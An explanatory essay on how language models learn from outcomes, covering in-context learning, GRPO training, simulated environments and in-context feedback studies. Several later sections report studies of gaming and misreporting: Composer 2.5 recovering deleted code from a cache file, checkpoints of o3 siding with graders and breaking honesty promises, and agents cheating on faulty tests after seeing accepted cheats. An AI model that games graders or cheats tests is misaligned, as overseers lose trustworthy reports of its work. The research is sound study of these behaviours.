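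It is much less certain that real language models work like these networks. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguished two claims that people often confuse: that some transformer weights perform gradient descent, and that ordinary pretraining on text produces such weights. For LLaMa-7B, a language model released in 2023, the hand-made construction would require more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, but far fewer are. LLaMa-7B's answers also depended on the order of the examples in its context, while gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remained an open hypothesis. Their evidence counts against gradient descent as the explanation of how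 language models learn in context, but does not settle whether they do so by some other method.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved something that holds for far more general networks. In a transformer, attention passes its result to a stage that multiplies it by a matrix of weights, *W*. Imagine a version with single numbers, where *W* is 3 and attention passes on 2 without the context and 4 with it. The context then raises the product from 6 to 12. Removing the context and changing *W* from 3 to 6 would have given 12 as well. For full-sized lists and matrices, the smallest change with this effect is

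ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

where A(x) is what attention passes on for the current token *x* alone, and A(C, x) is what it passes on with the context *C* in view. (The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, and ‖A(x)‖² is the sum of the squares of its entries.) With the single numbers above, this is 3 × 2 × 2 / 4 = 3. Dherin and colleagues extended the result to stacks of many layers. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the outputs with the context and with the altered weights agreed to about a millionth.

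This would be a weak basis for telling Sutton that the weights do change, because the computer never makes the change. The change also differs from one token to the next. If attention passed on 1 without the context and 4 with it, ΔW would be 9, so no single set of new weights can exactly replace the context. The result also holds for any context and any weights, including a page of nonsense given to an untrained network. Dherin and colleagues point out that any series of additions to *W* can be written as gradient descent on some loss. Their regression experiments are better evidence of learning, because the implied changes pointed in nearly the same direction as the changes from actual training on the same examples.

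### What a changing state cannot do

Whatever a frozen network learns lasts only as long as its state. Duan's and Wang's networks lost everything they had learned about a bandit when the researchers reset the hidden state. Laskin's transformer kept only its most recent steps, so new experience replaced old. A language model with external memory can recover some of its experience, but only what was written down. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that longer context windows don't change this, because they improve the use of temporary information without making it part of the weights. It also accepts that a rule kept in context can apply well to new cases.

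The state also has a limited size. If two different histories leave a frozen network in the same state, it will behave identically after both. A state of *b* bits therefore allows at most 2^b different policies, however much the agent has experienced. A two-armed bandit needs little state because only four numbers matter, the wins and losses on each arm. Over 100 pulls, 23 bits are enough to store them, whereas the full sequence of arms and results takes 200. Six months of work in a shop can't be summarized in four numbers, and it is hard to know in advance which details will matter.

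*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) found the same dependence in experiments. The size of a network's state was a better predictor of how well it could learn new tasks than the number of its weights. Transformers have an advantage here because attention can access everything in the context.

The most serious limit is that training determines what the state can represent. Suppose every arm in training pays out 1 with a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9. The ideal learner for that world considers only those two possibilities. If it then meets an arm that pays out with probability 0.6, after 60 wins and 40 losses the evidence favours 0.9 over 0.1 by 9²⁰ to 1. The learner will predict 0.9, and further pulls will only make it more certain. If each pull costs 0.7, it will keep paying for an arm that loses money. More experience can't help, because its learning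 rule gives 0.6 no probability. Somebody would have to change the rule, which is in the weights.

Real networks are less rigid than this ideal learner. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on pairs of arms whose win probabilities always added up to one, with the better arm always at 0.9 or always at 0.75. These networks also did well when the better arm's probability could take any value, but they did worse than networks with more suitable training when the two arms were unrelated. A network that has learned to treat a win on A as evidence against B will underestimate B when both arms are good.

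### Had the model already learned it?

This dependence on training gives weight to Javed's objection that a model with new context only uses what it had already learned. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) provides some support for the objection, with experiments suggesting that such an agent's hidden state works as a belief about which task it is facing. If so, a bandit network would already have learned how to play every bandit in its training range, and would only have to identify which one it had been given.

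A network with fixed weights can still learn a new fact from the results of its choices. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a network saw two photographs on each trial. Choosing one earned a point and choosing the other lost a point, and the winning photograph stayed the same for the whole episode. The researchers then froze the network's weights and tested it on photographs it had never seen. The successful networks guessed on the first trial and chose the winner on every later one. With the best settings, 43 per cent of training runs reached that level. The weights contained the rule that one photograph keeps winning, but they could not have contained which one it was, because the researchers had picked it at random.

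The objection would also rule out methods that Sutton and Javed accept. In temporal-difference learning, a programmer decides in advance how the agent responds to any surprise δ. The agent still learns, because it doesn't know beforehand which surprises it will meet. In the *Continual Learning Exam*'s equation, the update procedure *U* can be fixed in advance whether it changes the weights or the stored state.

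Javed's argument is stronger if it is about how far such learning can go. Changing the weights can alter how a model interprets everything it reads, while a change of state can only act through the interpretation the weights already provide. Even so, training can prepare a network for a very wide range of tasks. In the 2022 experiments on general-purpose in-context learning, networks trained on few tasks memorised them, those trained on more learned to recognise which task they faced, and those trained on still more learned how to learn new tasks. Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on ten-armed bandits where the odd-numbered arms were usually the good ones, then tested it on bandits where the even-numbered arms were usually better. It did nearly as well as the algorithm it had learned from.

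In principle, a network with fixed weights can learn an even wider range of things. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) shows how to build a fixed transformer that, when run repeatedly on its own output, trains a small two-layer network stored in its context. Such a transformer could learn anything the small network could. But people worked out its weights by hand, and pretraining on text is not guaranteed to produce anything similar.

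Javed told Sequoia Capital that many researchers had explored learning to learn between 2016 and 2018 using a prepared collection of problems, and that Oak Lab wants an agent to do this using a single stream of experience. The agent's learning procedure could then keep improving after release, which a frozen model's cannot. This may make little difference to the furniture shop, because a rule about which date to count from is a new fact of a very familiar kind. Javed's broader claim, that context works better when the weights can change as well, has some experimental support. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), adding reinforcement learning updates raised the average results of agents that were already learning from context.

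## Learning from outcomes before release

Language models learn from the consequences of their actions mostly before release. Developers place the model in a training environment with a task, the files and tools needed to attempt it, and a grader that scores the result. Outcome-based reinforcement learning then makes the actions in each attempt more or less likely, depending on the score. In his June 2026 essay, Patel says the leading laboratories are betting on training models on millions of checkable tasks across thousands of such environments. If the bet succeeds, a frozen model will start work with most of the skills it needs and pick up the rest from its context.

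### Four attempts at the same refund

Suppose a developer builds a practice version of the furniture shop, with the rule of 30 days from purchase and the customer who wants to return the lamp. At the end of each attempt, the grader looks at the shop's records and gives a reward of 1 if the agent refused the refund and 0 if it paid. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Software creates four identical copies of the shop, and the model handles the customer once in each. Its outputs are partly random, so the four attempts differ.
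2. The grader scores the attempts. The model counted from the purchase date in one and from the delivery date in the other three, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward, 0.25, from each reward. The success gets an advantage of 0.75, and each failure gets −0.25.
4. The program adjusts the weights so that the actions in the successful attempt become more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.
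5. The updated model moves on to another task.

The adjustment follows the policy gradient, the direction in which moving the weights raises the average reward fastest. If J(θ) is the average reward, then

∇J(θ) = E[ R Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | c_t; θ) ]

R is the reward for a whole attempt, a_t is the action at step *t*, and c_t is the context at that step. ∇ is the direction of steepest increase, so ∇ log π(a_t | c_t; θ) is the change in the weights that would make that action more likely. E is an average over the model's attempts, and the four attempts in the shop give a rough estimate of it. The formula doesn't require a description of how customers or payment systems behave, because their responses don't depend on θ.

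Subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the direction the same on average. The probabilities of all possible attempts must add up to one, so pushing them all up equally achieves nothing. The subtraction does make the estimate less erratic. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, uses the group's mean, so the advantage of attempt *i* in a group of *G* is

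A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G

To see how large one update is, suppose a single number *z* controls the probability *p* that the agent counts from purchase, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). At *z* = −1.10, *p* is 0.25. The gradient of the log probability is 1 − *p* = 0.75 when the agent counts from purchase and −*p* = −0.25 when it doesn't. Multiplying each gradient by its advantage and averaging gives (0.75 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.25) / 4, or about 0.19. With a step size of 1, *z* rises to −0.91 and *p* to about 0.29, so making the agent reliable would take many more rounds.

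GRPO's original version also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why Cursor dropped this step when training a coding model for its code editor. Suppose all four attempts solve a problem, but one is a little long-winded, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.99. The long-winded attempt has an advantage of −0.0075. Dividing by the standard deviation turns that into −1.73, the same penalty it would get if it were the only one of the four to fail.

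### When attempts carry no lesson

Now suppose the agent pays the refund in all four copies. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0, and every advantage is 0. The weights stay as they were, even if one of the attempts came within a single wrong subtraction of the right answer. Four successes give no signal either. If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that a group of *G* teaches it nothing is

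p^G + (1 − p)^G

If a model has probability *p* of solving a task, the chance that four attempts all succeed or all fail is 12.5 per cent when *p* is 0.5 but 96 per cent when *p* is 0.01. The model has to fail at a task sometimes and succeed sometimes, so this kind of training depends on pretraining for the first successes. The right difficulty also changes as the model improves. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model began to solve most of its training problems, so the company selected and created harder ones during the run. It used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for Composer 2.

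The agent also learns less from a success than one might hope, because a single reward covers every action in the attempt. If the agent greeted the customer twice and then counted the days correctly, the update makes both actions more likely. The effects on irrelevant actions should average out over many groups, but a long coding attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Cursor gives the example of an agent that calls a nonexistent tool, gets an error message and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The mistake hardly affects the final reward.

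In such cases, the company inserted a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities. It then trained the model, on that turn only, to give similar probabilities without the hint. This assigns credit much more precisely, but someone has to decide what to hint at.

The policy gradient also assumes on-policy data, meaning attempts by the current version of the model. Suppose an older version took some approach in half of its attempts and the current version takes it in a tenth. That approach then appears five times too often in a batch of old attempts. Reweighting the old attempts can correct for this, but the correction for each attempt is the product of the corrections for its tokens, so small differences compound over a long attempt. If the two versions' probabilities differ by 1 per cent on each of 1,000 tokens,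 all in the same direction, the correction is a factor of about 21,000.

Cursor therefore sends new weights to its running agents after every training step, and an agent can receive them in the middle of an attempt. So the model's weights change while it works, as Sutton wants, but the changes are based on how other attempts turned out. These updates stop when training ends.

### What this training has achieved

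DeepSeek made the approach standard practice in January 2025, when it released DeepSeek-R1 with its weights and an account of its training. OpenAI had released a comparable reasoning model, o1, four months earlier, but had published little about the method. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied GRPO to a pretrained model without first training it on worked solutions. The main reward was for a correct final answer, which a program could check. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training. It also began to write longer chains of reasoning and to go back over its steps, though DeepSeek had not directly rewarded either.

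By 2026, developers were training agents on whole software projects. Cursor built Composer 2 from the open model Kimi K2.5, which scored 36.0 on CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor engineers' working sessions. After further pretraining on code and then reinforcement learning, Composer 2 scored 61.3, close to GPT-5.4's 63.9 and above the 58.2 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, it scored 73.7, barely above the 73.0 that Kimi K2.5's developer had reported for the original model. Cursor thinks public tests correspond only loosely to real work, partly because models may have seen the answers. But the larger gain on CursorBench could also mean that the training helped most on tasks similar to the training tasks.

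Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more consistently. Several studies have found that a model's average success rate rises while its best-of-*K* rate, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds, stays flat. This suggests the model could already find the solutions and has become better at picking them. Cursor found that both rates rose for Composer 2 and took this as a sign that training had widened the range of problems the model could solve.

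The evidence is weaker than it looks, because best-of-*K* also rises when a model succeeds more often at something it could already do. If a model's success rate goes from 1 to 10 per cent, its chance of at least one success in eight attempts goes from 8 to 57 per cent, even if it finds no new kind of solution. The distinction may not matter much to a furniture shop if its agent used to count the days correctly one time in a hundred and now does so every time.

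### Building a practice workplace

Training helps most on tasks like those it covers, so Cursor tried to make Composer 2's training as much like its use after release as possible. Each attempt at a task runs in its own virtual computer with a full set of programming tools, including a browser. The model uses the same tools as in the released product, and Cursor runs a second copy of its production system so that features such as code search behave as they would for a customer. One cluster of machines can start over 500 of these virtual computers per second and manage hundreds of thousands.

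CursorBench shows how much ordinary tests differ from real programming work. Its requests are shorter than those in the public tests that Cursor compared (a median of 390 characters, versus 1,185 to 3,055), but its solutions change more code (a median of 181 lines, versus 7 to 10). In one task, a programmer complains that a process reports failure even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The agent has to search the program's logs, ignore unrelated warnings and trace the fault to a bug in a separate tool that translates the code.

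Even this practice differs from work in use. Cursor deliberately made some tools stricter in training, to teach the model to call them precisely, and removed others. It also limited the agents' access to the internet, so that they couldn't affect anything outside. The larger differences come from the fact that a developer can prepare and repeat a practice task:

| | Training before release | Learning during deployment |
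|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tasks? | The developer | Customers and employers |
| Does the world reset? | Yes, to an identical copy | No, and other people keep changing it |
| How many attempts are allowed? | As many as the developer will pay for | Usually one |
| Who defines success? | The developer, through a grader | The user or employer, who may never spell it out |
| How delayed is the outcome? | Usually until the end of the attempt | Seconds to years, and it may never reach the agent |
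| Does the lesson concern this user? | Rarely | Often |

GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task, so it can't learn from a single attempt. When a real customer returns a lamp, there is only one attempt, and its reward is the group average. The advantage is therefore zero whether the agent was right or wrong. To learn from that refund, the agent would need something else to compare it with, such as the running estimate of future reward in Sutton's temporal-difference learning, or an accountant's explanation of what went wrong.

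Models have improved much faster at coding than at operating websites, even though it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item. Patel thinks this is partly because a task must also be "grindable", meaning that thousands of agents can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. A developer can copy a code repository a thousand times, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Patel acknowledges other reasons, such as the smaller supply of good visual training data, and he expects developers to solve the website problem by building copies of common sites. But he sees no way to do the same for winning a court case or building a company, where the outcome may take years and nobody can rerun events to find out which decision mattered.

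### Who repairs the simulator?

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed objected that training environments leave people to do part of the learning. One interviewer pointed out that newer self-driving companies train mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulators. He assumed that they had trained a car, found that it behaved unacceptably on real roads, corrected the simulator and tried again. In that process, the car learns from a simulator that the engineers improve using what they learn from the real world. He argued that if the engineers all went on holiday, nobody would be there to decide what good training data looks like.

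His other example was a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. To train one in simulation, a developer would first need experts who understood echolocation well enough to simulate it, but a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need those experts. Javed still wants agents to use simulators, but ones they build themselves from experience, so that they can correct them when they find errors.

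Composer's training partly supports his view. Cursor noticed that the model had started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and sometimes using only the command line, so the company added rewards to discourage such habits. Training Composer 2.5 raised a harder problem. For some tasks, Cursor had removed a feature from a working program and asked the model to rewrite it. The model once found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code. This is reward hacking, because the model earned the reward without doing what the task was meant to teach, and people had to close the loophole.

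But automated monitoring tools had helped to find the loopholes, so people don't have to spot every one. Other parts of the work may also be automated. Patel expects AI to build copies of websites once it codes well enough. He also speculates that a future model might write practice environments for one user and train in them, which he calls dreaming. That would be close to the self-made simulators Javed wants. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder predicts that robotics developers will build simulators from real data, train robots in them and send the robots back into the world.

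All of these methods still need information from the real world. If the furniture shop decides in March to count from delivery after all, an agent can keep practising with the old rule and get full marks. Only information from the real shop, such as a customer's complaint or a new line in the policy, can show that the simulator is out of date. Javed's argument is strongest for changes like this one and weaker for skills such as reading a policy or checking a date, which stay much the same from shop to shop.

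### Can broad practice replace learning on the job?

Patel presents the case for relying on those general skills in order to question it. By Patel's estimate, models are about a millionth as efficient as people at learning from training examples, but a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of conversations. Users need the model to learn quickly within a conversation, and models have become better at this as developers have done more reinforcement learning. If they keep improving at learning over longer periods, developers may not need to change the weights during deployment.

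The bandit networks of 2016 learned to explore because each training episode was long enough for early discoveries to increase later rewards. A coding attempt has the same structure. An agent writes a program, runs the tests, tries something else if one fails, and gets the reward only if the final program works. Training on such attempts plausibly strengthens whatever helps the model learn from a failed test, as well as its knowledge of programming.

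Cursor applied the same idea to memory. When an attempt outgrows the context window, Composer 2 writes a summary and continues from that. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the code, so training discourages summaries that lose something important. This led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than prompting a model for a summary. A frozen model can therefore have learned what to keep in its summaries before it is deployed. This partly addresses Patel's complaint that a summary had left out the reason for an optimisation, although an attempt at one coding task is much shorter than six months in an office.

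How far such habits carry over to unfamiliar work is an open question, as Patel says. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has remarked that models may do worse on contexts longer than those they trained on, and Patel takes this as a bad sign. He reasons that if practice on short tasks doesn't prepare a model for long ones, practice on office tasks may not prepare it to build a business. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark, which concerns the length of text, not the difficulty of the work. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, was more hopeful in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a discussion Patel published in September. Millidge could imagine models mastering every environment people build for them and still disappointing in the real world, but he thought this unlikely because reinforcement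 learning was already producing skills that generalised.

Even in the optimistic case, broad training doesn't change the last row of the table. It can make an agent more likely to ask which date this shop counts from, but it can't supply the answer.

### Learning what the grader wants

An agent learns from the outcomes that its grader scores, so a grader that measured customer satisfaction would have rewarded the three attempts that paid for the lamp. Even a correct grader can leave a subtler problem, because a model can earn full marks either by doing what its developer wants or by working out what the grader will reward and doing that. As long as both approaches lead to the same behaviour, they earn the same rewards, and the rewards give no basis for training to favour one over the other.

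*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish models that seek reward from models that serve their users. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. A model that serves its users should follow the users' preference in both cases, and one that seeks reward should follow the grader's.

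Models often recognise preferences stated in the prompt as a test, so the researchers didn't simply state them there. One model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward it for doing so. To check the method, the researchers also trained models to please a known party. In a test on short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

One study compared checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are versions of the weights saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the alternative was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the models' preferences changed comparatively little.

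In another test, the model had promised to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87 per cent of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent if they described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded, though its rate was already close to 87 per cent before it had seen any documents. Neither checkpoint was a version of o3 that OpenAI released.

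Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 and its training differ from the original model and its training in many ways, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Training on reward hacking seems to increase the tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests, and found an average shift towards the grader's preference of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

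In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and co-authors from four organisations propose a general theory of which traits spread during reinforcement learning and why. They also developed a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more common, and tested it on several training set-ups and models. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

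The earlier post *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model to illustrate how that could happen. In each attempt, the language model either reasons about what the grader wants or relies on skills specific to the task, and success strengthens whichever it used. It can practice reasoning about graders in every environment, but it practices handling lamp refunds only on refund tasks. Reasoning about graders can therefore become dominant even if it was rare at first, though the rarer it was, the more environments this takes. The result assumes that such reasoning gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as other skills do. *Physics of RL* also describes several of its simplifications as unrealistic, such as sorting every attempt into reward-seeking or not.

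The variety that developers hope will make later learning unnecessary could thus also produce models that look for a grader wherever they work. But variety should favour any habit that helps across many tasks. As one reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out, arithmetic also carries over between tasks, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. The same is true of checking which date a deadline runs from.

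## Experiments on correcting mistakes within one session

A frozen model has its best chance of learning from a mistake while the mistake is still in its context. Sutton predicts that even then, an unexpected outcome won't change what the model does. Researchers can test this by letting a model fail, showing it the failure and asking it to try again. A better score afterwards does not refute the prediction, because extra attempts alone raise the chance of success. A model that solves a task in a fifth of its independent attempts has a 67 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five, even if it learns nothing. A fair test therefore compares a model that is shown its failures with one that gets the same number of fresh attempts. The result also depends on whether the model gets no feedback, is told only whether it was right or wrong, or gets information that helps locate the mistake,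 such as the output of a failed test.

### Looking again without feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again, with no outside information. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one review and 89.0 after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8 per cent to 38.1 after one review. The models couldn't reliably judge their own answers, so they often replaced right ones with wrong ones.

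Earlier researchers had reported gains from self-correction, but they had used the answer key to stop the process once the model was right. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7 per cent on CommonSenseQA. This method keeps every right answer and retries only the wrong ones, so the score can't fall. On a question with five options, a program that guessed at random and never repeated a rejected answer would be right within three guesses 60 per cent of the time.

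Those models are long out of date, and the finding no longer holds as a general rule. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and argues that the effect depends on the task. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a researcher named Li found that weaker models fix a larger share of their own mistakes than stronger models, since the mistakes stronger models still make are harder to correct. Newer models also do some checking before they answer, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to do, which should leave fewer easy mistakes for a later review to catch.

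*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki et al., 2026) measured how much of models' improvement over repeated attempts comes from retrying alone. Open-weight models got up to ten attempts at each problem, stopping at the first success. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, retrying with earlier attempts in view raised average accuracy by 20.7 percentage points. The gain was 24.7 points when the models also wrote feedback for themselves, and 36.9 points when another model gave the feedback. The last figure is somewhat inflated because it uses whichever feedback model worked best for each model tested.

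### A verdict or an explanation

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared fresh attempts with two kinds of feedback on the same 40 programming tasks from the HumanEval Pro benchmark. Each model had five attempts. In the "fresh attempts" condition, it never saw its earlier code. In the "verdict only" condition, it saw that code and a message that it had failed hidden tests. In the "failed tests shown" condition, it also saw up to two of those tests, usually with the expected and actual outputs. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

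| Model | Fresh attempts | Verdict only | Failed tests shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |

Sonnet gained 26 points when it was told only that its code had failed, not why, which is evidence against Sutton's prediction. Some of the gain may come from the model seeing its old code and not submitting it again, but that is also a response to experience. The last column calls for more caution because the failed tests reveal part of what the grader checks.

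A verdict helps only if the model can find the fault itself. In the furniture shop, an agent told only that a refund was wrong might suspect the price or the condition of the lamp before it thought of the date. Yen and colleagues also used tasks with many requirements, such as reviewing a podcast under 18 rules. With only a verdict, five models fixed 34.4 per cent of the requirements they had failed at first, about the same as with fresh attempts (36.5 per cent) or with criticism from a model that didn't know the grading criteria (36.8 per cent). When the critic knew the criteria, they fixed 73.8 per cent. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) found a similar advantage when four models translated English requirements into formal logic. All four did 9.6 to 26.5 points better with specific corrections than with an instruction to try again.

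Models also ignore clear feedback. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted exactly the same code in 48 per cent of its revisions, while Sonnet never did. In another task, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side jobs and was instructed to decline off-topic questions. When a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, the model answered. After being told that it should have declined, it answered four more times and changed only the side job it recommended. An AI annotator judged that 44 per cent of 842 revisions addressed all the feedback and 22 per cent addressed none of it. Some revisions that addressed all of it still failed because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met.

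Models can recover from many mistakes when they can keep experimenting. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) studied play on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. In 119 successful runs, language models recovered from 728 of 822 failed attempts and corrected 451 of 593 wrong conclusions about how a game worked. People recovered from 916 of 1,002 failed attempts. The models' rates would probably be lower if they included unsuccessful runs, but the results show that a model can correct a false belief about its surroundings during a task.

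### Deciding what to try

An agent that learns from outcomes also has to choose actions whose outcomes are informative. The bandit networks of 2016 learned to do this by training on bandit problems. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested whether general-purpose language models could do it without such training. In the main version of the test, one of five buttons gave a reward 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 40 per cent, and the prompt listed every press and result so far.

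With the basic prompt, GPT-4 permanently stopped pressing the best button in more than 60 per cent of runs, the same flaw as in the greedy rule. Across 32 prompt designs and three models, only one combination explored well. It used GPT-4, a hint about the need to explore, step-by-step reasoning, and a summary of how often each button had been pressed and had paid out. Without the summary, the same set-up failed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues concluded that models might explore poorly in more complex settings, where nobody knows how to write such a summary.

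Newer models still explore unevenly. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) gave the arms names that hinted at which one was best, sometimes misleadingly, and measured regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best arm. With three arms, Qwen3-32B's regret was 0.00 with helpful names and 0.79 with misleading ones. In a version about clothing, OLMo-3.1-32B kept choosing one misleadingly named arm through turn nine and had a regret of 1.00. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tried nearly all the arms and had a regret of 0.17 to 0.27 with misleading names.

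*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) gave models a limited number of noisy measurements to find the best option. GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September 2026, lost 0.93 points through poor exploration and 0.16 through choosing badly among the options it had measured. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.70 and 0.38, respectively. Both models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so the results may understate what they can do.

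### Does the reward matter?

In-context reinforcement learning shows a model its past attempts and their rewards. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reward Is Enough* on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 made 50 attempts at each of 100 problems. After each attempt, another copy of GPT-4.1 scored the steps, and the next prompt included all the earlier attempts and scores. The model solved 90 per cent of the problems at least once, compared with 49 per cent for independent attempts.

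The scores seem to have contributed to this gain. Every second prompt also told the model to try something different from all its earlier answers, but that instruction worked much less well without scores, and performance also fell when the reward was absent. In a harder test, the model had to reproduce the abstracts of scientific papers published after its training data ended, and it received a score for how much of the real abstract it matched. It was still improving after 200 attempts, while independent sampling soon levelled off. Because the model could not have seen these abstracts in training, this is the best evidence that it was using the reward.

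*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers had Qwen-3.5-9B attempt programming tasks up to 50 times, and science experiments in a text-based simulation called ScienceWorld up to 10 times. On every benchmark, the model did better when it saw its past attempts and their rewards than when it started afresh each time. The gains were almost as large when the researchers randomised the rewards, removed them, or flipped them so that the worst attempts had the highest rewards.

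They then gave six models fixed sets of past attempts at programming tasks, making 360 pairs of model and task. In 213 pairs, seeing the attempts didn't help. In 133, it helped, but the true rewards did no better than random or flipped ones. The true rewards beat both in only 14 pairs, and chance could account for some of those.

The two studies used different models and mostly different tasks, so both may be right. Kwon and colleagues tested only small and mid-sized models. The reward may also have added little on their programming tasks, because a model can often judge a program by reading it, but it cannot judge this way how closely a guess matches an abstract it has never seen.

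### Failed attempts as examples to copy

Rewards had little effect, so the past attempts must have helped in some other way. Kwon and colleagues found that the model treated them as examples to imitate, including the failures. Without seeing any past attempts, Qwen-3.5-9B reproduced its lowest-scoring program 0.7 per cent of the time. With that program among the examples and no scores, the rate rose to 3.1 per cent, and adding its true low score reduced the rate only to 2.5 per cent. Showing the model its failure therefore made it more likely to repeat that failure, even with the low score attached, whereas outcome-based reinforcement learning makes a failed action less likely.

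*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found a much larger effect in very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. After a command to a software tool failed and the error message entered the context, the probability that the model would choose the same command from four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of this increase (83 per cent) came from having the command's text in the context, regardless of the error message's content. Replacing the command with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76 per cent of the effect. Deleting the failure from the context altogether led to more exact repeats, because it put the model back in the situation that had produced the mistake.

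The tendency to copy earlier mistakes weakened as models grew, but larger agents still show it. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) added failed actions and their error messages to agents' histories, and success rates fell by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than when it added neutral text of the same length. Sonnet 4.6 improved in Yen and colleagues' experiment even though it could still see its failed code, so a capable model can often overcome this tendency by working out what went wrong.

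### Agents that copy accepted cheating

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what agents learn from the outcomes of other agents' actions. Each programming problem included one faulty test that correct code always failed. An agent could pass it only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete a task. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

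When working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. But the team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents were given that sentence and an empty record, 44 per cent cheated. A later experiment isolated the effect of seeing a cheat by adding one accepted cheat to the record, which raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent, and from 9 to 86 per cent for the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

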